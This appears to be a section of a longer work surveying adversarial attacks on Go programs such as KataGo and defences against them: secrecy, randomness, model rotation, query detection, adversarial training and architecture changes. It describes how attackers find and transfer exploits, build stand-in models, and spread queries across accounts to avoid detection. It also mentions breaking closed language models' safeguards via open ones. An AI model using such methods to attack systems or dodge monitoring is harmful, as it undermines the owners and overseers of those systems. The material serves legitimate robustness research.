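Top professionals have since learned of the trick. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, explained in a livestream that people can beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be terrible players. He credited the discovery to researchers who had set very weak programs against strong ones, and said the method can work even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He was sure he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw when he played it. Nobody has tested this, and DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

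A program that could run KataGo's network, not these players, discovered the weakness over about a million training games, and people learned it from the records. Prediction therefore seems to matter more for finding an attack than for carrying it out. Secrecy could have prevented the discovery only if every strong program with the same flaw had been private, but KataGo was public.

### Shared flaws in private programs

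The evidence for the second premise comes from transfer between programs. The ring attacker's win rate fell from over 97% against KataGo to below 10% against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A private program might be similarly protected from an attack developed against a public one.

That is a large reduction, but how much it helps depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who needs only one win and can play 50 games with a 6% chance of winning each has about a 95% chance of getting it.

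A person who understands the flaw can do better than the unmodified program. Tseng and colleagues list two closed-source programs, FineArt and Golaxy, among those that the ring attack beats. A later attack on KataGo shows why the program does worse. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the network from December 2023 but did poorly against most other KataGo networks of the same design. KataGo's developer later found that older networks misjudged the resulting positions too. They apparently had the same flaw, but the attacking program had learned only how to lead one network into it.

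The third premise is wrong because keeping the weights private does not hide the victim's behaviour. An attacker who can play against or query the program can collect examples of its behaviour and train a stand-in on them. The attacker can also use a public system as the stand-in. Some attackers practised on small open language models and then broke the safeguards of closed ones.

Language models with public weights tend to be fairly close to closed ones in general ability. *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) tracks both groups' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Between 2023 and 2026, the public models kept catching up with the closed ones but never took a material lead. This is an investor's summary of a popularity measure, and it does not show whether the two groups make the same mistakes. That matters to an attacker, because a weaker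 model that makes the victim's mistakes is more useful than one that is as strong as the victim but makes different mistakes.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Designers who follow this principle publish the method, invite others to attack it, and keep only the key private.

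A network's weights make a poor secret key. A cipher's key is short and random, its owner can replace it in moments, and an enemy can learn practically nothing about it from messages encrypted with a good cipher, however many they read. The weights of the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked took about 21,700 GPU-days to train (days on one V100 graphics processor), and every move KataGo plays gives some information about them. Replacing the weights may not help, because programs with completely different weights share the ring weakness.

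Under Kerckhoffs's principle, owners should judge a system by how it would do against an attacker with full access to it, because weights can leak and the attacker may already have a good substitute for them. By that standard, a private program that has never faced such an attacker is untested. The principle does not require owners to publish their weights, and publishing them helps attackers. As Tseng and colleagues point out, anyone with a copy of a Go program can win half their games against it without any training, by playing the copy's moves.

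Secrecy also makes such tests harder for outsiders. In the football experiments of Casper, Killian and colleagues, black-box attackers needed ten times as much training as attackers that saw the victim's activations. An outside tester who can only play against the victim may also need much more training, or may run out of money before finding the flaw. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need deeper access, and that legal and technical safeguards could provide it without making the weights public.

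KataGo's openness helped the owners of closed Go programs, who could learn about the ring weakness from research that would have been much harder to do on their own programs. It also helped KataGo, whose developer began training against the attack in December 2022, about a month after the first version of the paper appeared.

### Random moves

A victim can also try to make itself harder to predict, most simply by raising the temperature $\tau$. A reply it would normally pick with probability $p_i$ then gets a probability proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$.

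In the small game, A pays the attacker 0.5, or 0.6 if the victim errs, and the trap B pays 0.1 or 1.0. For a victim that errs 10% of the time after A and 80% after B at a temperature of 1, changing the temperature gives:

| Temperature | Errors after A | Errors after B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 25% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
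| Very high | 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A-MCTS-S averages over the victim's probabilities, so an attacker that knows them can calculate the value of B exactly without knowing which reply the victim will draw. Randomness helps the victim after B only because it moves some probability from the mistake to the correct reply. After A, where the victim used to play well, it moves some probability to the mistake instead. Even at the highest temperature, the attacker gets 0.55, compared with 0.50 against a victim that always replies correctly.

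Choosing moves at random helps less in Go than in this example, because a typical position has hundreds of legal moves and most of them are bad. When KataGo's ring is in danger, most of its likely moves are elsewhere on the board and lose the ring, so choosing at random among its likely moves usually just replaces one losing move with another.

In rock-paper-scissors, randomness is a complete defence, because every predictable choice loses to something. In Go, the players take turns and no information is hidden, so every position has at least one move that is best even if the opponent knows it is coming. A victim that finds such a move does not need to be unpredictable.

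Some randomness is still useful. If a victim always plays the same move in the same position, an attacker that wins once can repeat the whole game and win again. The victim can prevent this without weakening its play by choosing randomly among equally good moves. This does little against an attacker that searches afresh before each move, since that attacker only has to respond to the move the victim actually played.

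Randomness can also spoil a long trap. If the victim has ten turns to escape and a 5% chance of playing the right move by luck on each, the trap works only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. But a victim that picks unlikely moves often enough to escape this way will also pick bad ones in ordinary games.

KataGo was already slightly random in these experiments. Tseng and colleagues list a temperature of 0.5 early in its games, falling to 0.1. At 0.1, if one move has 60% of the visits and another has 40%, KataGo chooses the first more than 98% of the time, so the experiments test randomness as a defence only weakly. The random numbers behind these choices resemble a cipher's key more than the weights do, because the program can draw new ones for every game.

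### Changing the model

An owner can replace the victim while the attacker is still preparing, or keep several versions and pick one for each game. An attacker that cannot tell which version it faces may decide against a trap, as it did in the small game when it was unsure of the victim's type. But if the same version plays a second game, the attacker can use the first to identify it.

Rotating between versions of a system works as a defence only if the versions have different weaknesses. Rotating between KataGo networks would probably have protected KataGo from the gift attacker, which had specialised in one network. It would have done little against a ring attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against a succession of networks released between August and December 2023. That attacker beat every network of the same design until KataGo's developer added positions from the attacker's games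 to the training data.

Ordinary updates thus didn't stop the attack, but an update aimed at it did, until Tseng and colleagues retrained an older attacker for 293 GPU-days and beat the new network too. An owner who updates a program frequently gains the time this retraining takes, provided the attacker can't run the new version in advance.

### Detecting and adapting to an attacker

A stateful defence keeps a record of what each user has done. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed one for image classifiers in 2020. Attackers without access to a classifier's weights often send it many slightly altered copies of one picture, so the defence compares each query with the same user's earlier ones and flags users whose queries are too similar.

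An attacker that ran a hosted Go program inside its search would be conspicuous in a similar way. At 600 visits per move, it could send hundreds of positions that all continue from the same one. Students who use a program to analyse their games also send many related positions, so the owner would have to distinguish them from attackers. An attacker could spread its queries over several accounts, though that takes effort and slows the search.

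Detecting suspicious queries does not help if the attacker runs its own copy of the victim, because the owner sees only the final game. Keeping the weights private forces the attacker to query the victim, and detection makes those queries risky, so secrecy and detection work better together. A good substitute model weakens both defences, because the attacker can do most of its planning offline.

Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it. This breaks the attack's assumption that the victim is a fixed part of the environment. In their experiments, a victim usually learned to beat a particular attacker much faster than that attacker had learned to beat the victim, which gives some reason for optimism. But the victim can only learn from attacks it sees, so someone who trains in private on a frozen copy can win at least the first game. Opponents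 could also use the victim's learning to teach it bad habits.

### Training on known attacks

Secrecy and unpredictability leave the flaw in place. A simple hard-coded rule against passing too early stopped the passing attack, but nobody has found such a rule for rings. KataGo's developer instead started some of its self-play games from positions based on the ring attack. These made up 0.08% of its games at first, and later a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more kinds of ring.

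This defence worked well against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, reports that a May 2023 network playing without search won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it. Later networks with search never lost to it.

Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker, which raised its win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% as much computation as the defence. The 92% is presumably against a victim that searches fairly little, because the best retrained attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one, with a larger ring.

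The 8% figure seems to compare the attacker's retraining, which took about 1,450 GPU-days, with the 18,400 GPU-days that KataGo's main training run used between the start of the defence and May 2024. But more than 99% of KataGo's games in that period were ordinary self-play, which made it stronger in general. The games that started from special positions probably took fewer than 100 GPU-days. If only those games are counted as defence, the attacker used far more compute than the defender, though the defender still lost.

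The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives up two stones and then cannot recapture one, because doing so would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. The attacker sets up the position so that capturing the two stones also saves a group that should have died. In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered such a gift at move 206, when accepting it would not yet have helped the attacker, and made a damaging one at move 344.

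The mistake is surprising because KataGo receives information about which moves the superko rule forbids. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the research, KataGo's developer suggested that the network seemed to have learned that the shape is safe and missed a rare exception. Similar shapes are common in real games, but the stones usually arrive in an order that makes the rule irrelevant and the gift harmless. Changing the superko rule in these positions did not change the network's predictions.

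In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training. The gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% against the December network to 0% in 200 games against a network from May, with both networks using 512 visits. The win rate of the ring attacker that had trained on successive networks fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The attacker with the larger ring then beat the May network.

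Human players can also replicate these attacks, with varying difficulty. Pelrine's gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo offered no gift. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits with the ring attack that won 65%. The larger ring worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

KataGo's developer thinks rings are hard to fix because they rarely occur in self-play and have an enormous number of variations. A ring can be large or small, for example, and the group inside it can be safe, doomed or undecided. Each attacker finds one or two variations that KataGo misjudges and has no reason to look for the rest. A few tenths of a percent of the training games cannot cover every variation, so the network has to generalise from the ones it has seen.

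People do generalise in this way. A player can defend against most of these rings by capturing the attacker's weak group inside the ring before losing the ring itself, and the variations barely change how hard that is. Tseng and colleagues base a standard of robustness on this comparison with human players. A program meets it if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result on purpose. None of the defended programs they tested met the standard.

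### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat an attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. In each defensive phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though an amateur can beat such attackers almost every time.

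The ninth attacker beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the attacker took 26% as much computation as training the victim, counting all previous training on both sides. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The network from before the nine rounds won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits.

An attacker that has taken part in all nine rounds might be unusually well adapted to its victim, so Tseng and colleagues trained two others that had never played against the intermediate versions. One started from the early copy of the ring attacker and used less than 5% as much computation as the victim. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished ring attacker and won 91% at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. Both attackers used rings again.

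The defence therefore gave some protection against new attackers when KataGo searched a lot. It is unclear whether the two attackers would have overcome it with more training. They had stopped improving, but the original ring attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against victims that searched a lot.

Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The attack used more compute than the defence in every round, though the ratio varied a good deal. Fixing a known weakness evidently takes relatively little compute, but an owner who has to find the weaknesses first must also train the attackers, as Tseng and colleagues did here.

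The ratio favours a defender who sees every attack and can respond before it does much damage. Losing a few games of Go while waiting for an update is harmless, but when a single successful attack does serious harm, even an easy fix comes too late for the first victim.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which build their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. This might explain why they misjudge large rings. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so it could in principle process a whole ring at once.

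Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this type from scratch. With 32,768 visits, it played at roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original ring attacker, which had never played such a network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

This rules out convolution as the sole cause, but it is weaker evidence about how robust a fully trained transformer would be. The program had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with tens of thousands for KataGo. Retraining the attacker took about 410 GPU-days, so it did not have the large compute advantage it had elsewhere.

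A hybrid design has had more encouraging results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network and compared it with a purely convolutional one. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. They then played 720 games against the original ring attacker, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the hybrid in 23.9%.

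The hybrid clearly evaluated these rings better, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against it. KataGo's 2023 networks did even better against the same unmodified attacker and then lost to new attackers, so the result is little evidence of how the hybrid would fare against an adaptive attack.

KataGo has changed since these tests. Its update log lists much stronger networks in March and April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks and that they make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Both sources describe ordinary playing strength, and a lack of it was not why KataGo lost to the ring attacker. Ke Jie's remarks in August 2026 suggest that players still regard the weakness as real, but he did not say which program or version he meant.

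### More search by the victim

An owner can also leave the network alone and let it search more before each move. The table shows how often attackers beat the defended programs at different levels of search:

| Defended program | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, trained on successive networks | – | 65% | 27% |
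| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from the early copy | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from the ring attacker | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | – | – | 78% |

Search by the victim nearly eliminates some attacks and only weakens others. The gift attack also does badly against a victim that searches a lot. KataGo's developer explains that the network overlooks something only two or three moves ahead, which a search can easily reach. Rings can require the victim to search much further ahead, and the original ring attacker of Wang and colleagues could still beat KataGo at ten million visits per move.

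Tseng and colleagues found that extra search improved KataGo's results more slowly against the strongest attackers than against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. KataGo needed more search to beat these attackers, which lose to amateurs, than to beat its superhuman copy.

More victim search also increases the computation needed to develop the attack, because each training game takes longer. When Tseng and colleagues moved one attacker from 256 to 1,024 visits of victim search, the computation it needed rose roughly in proportion. An attacker can partly avoid this by training against a victim with little search and relying on the attack to work against one that searches more. Apart from what they inherited from the original ring attacker, none of the attackers in the table trained against more than 1,024 visits, and several still won often at 65,536. The victim, meanwhile, has to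 do its extra search on every move of every game, including those against ordinary opponents.

### Training against many opponents

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem. A program that plays only against copies of itself gets little training on rings, because neither side builds them. Training against a varied population of opponents might expose more weaknesses. They call this approach promising and cite earlier work on it, including Czempin and Gleave's *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), but did not try it on Go.

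*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a small example of training against both fixed and learning opponents. In each match, the learner plays many rounds against the same opponent, so it can look for patterns. With probability $p$, that opponent is another learner of the same kind that is still training. Otherwise it is one of 43 fixed programs, chosen at random. Playing the fixed programs teaches the learner to exploit predictable play, while the other learner can exploit it if it becomes predictable itself. The method is partly based on the restricted Nash response, which balances the same two aims.

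Training against a population of programs protects a victim only from the kinds of play those programs produce. Forty-three ordinary Go programs would rarely build a ring, so the victim would learn no more about rings than it does from self-play. The population therefore needs some members that deliberately search for weaknesses.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that adds such members automatically. It keeps a growing list of policies and repeatedly computes an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new policy as an approximate best response to that mixture, and adds it to the list. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, instead learns an approximate Nash equilibrium directly. Tseng and colleagues suggest that either method might discover attacks like the ring attack during training and remove the weakness before anyone exploits it. Stratego's game tree is far larger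 than Go's, so the size of Go's game tree alone does not rule out equilibrium learning.

The main obstacle to PSRO is probably compute, because every new best response means training another attack. In the nine-round experiment, an attack took about 570 GPU-days on average. At that rate, a hundred attacks would take 57,000 GPU-days, more than KataGo's entire training run up to May 2024. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the victim's internal activations instead of searching for whole games that lead it into error.
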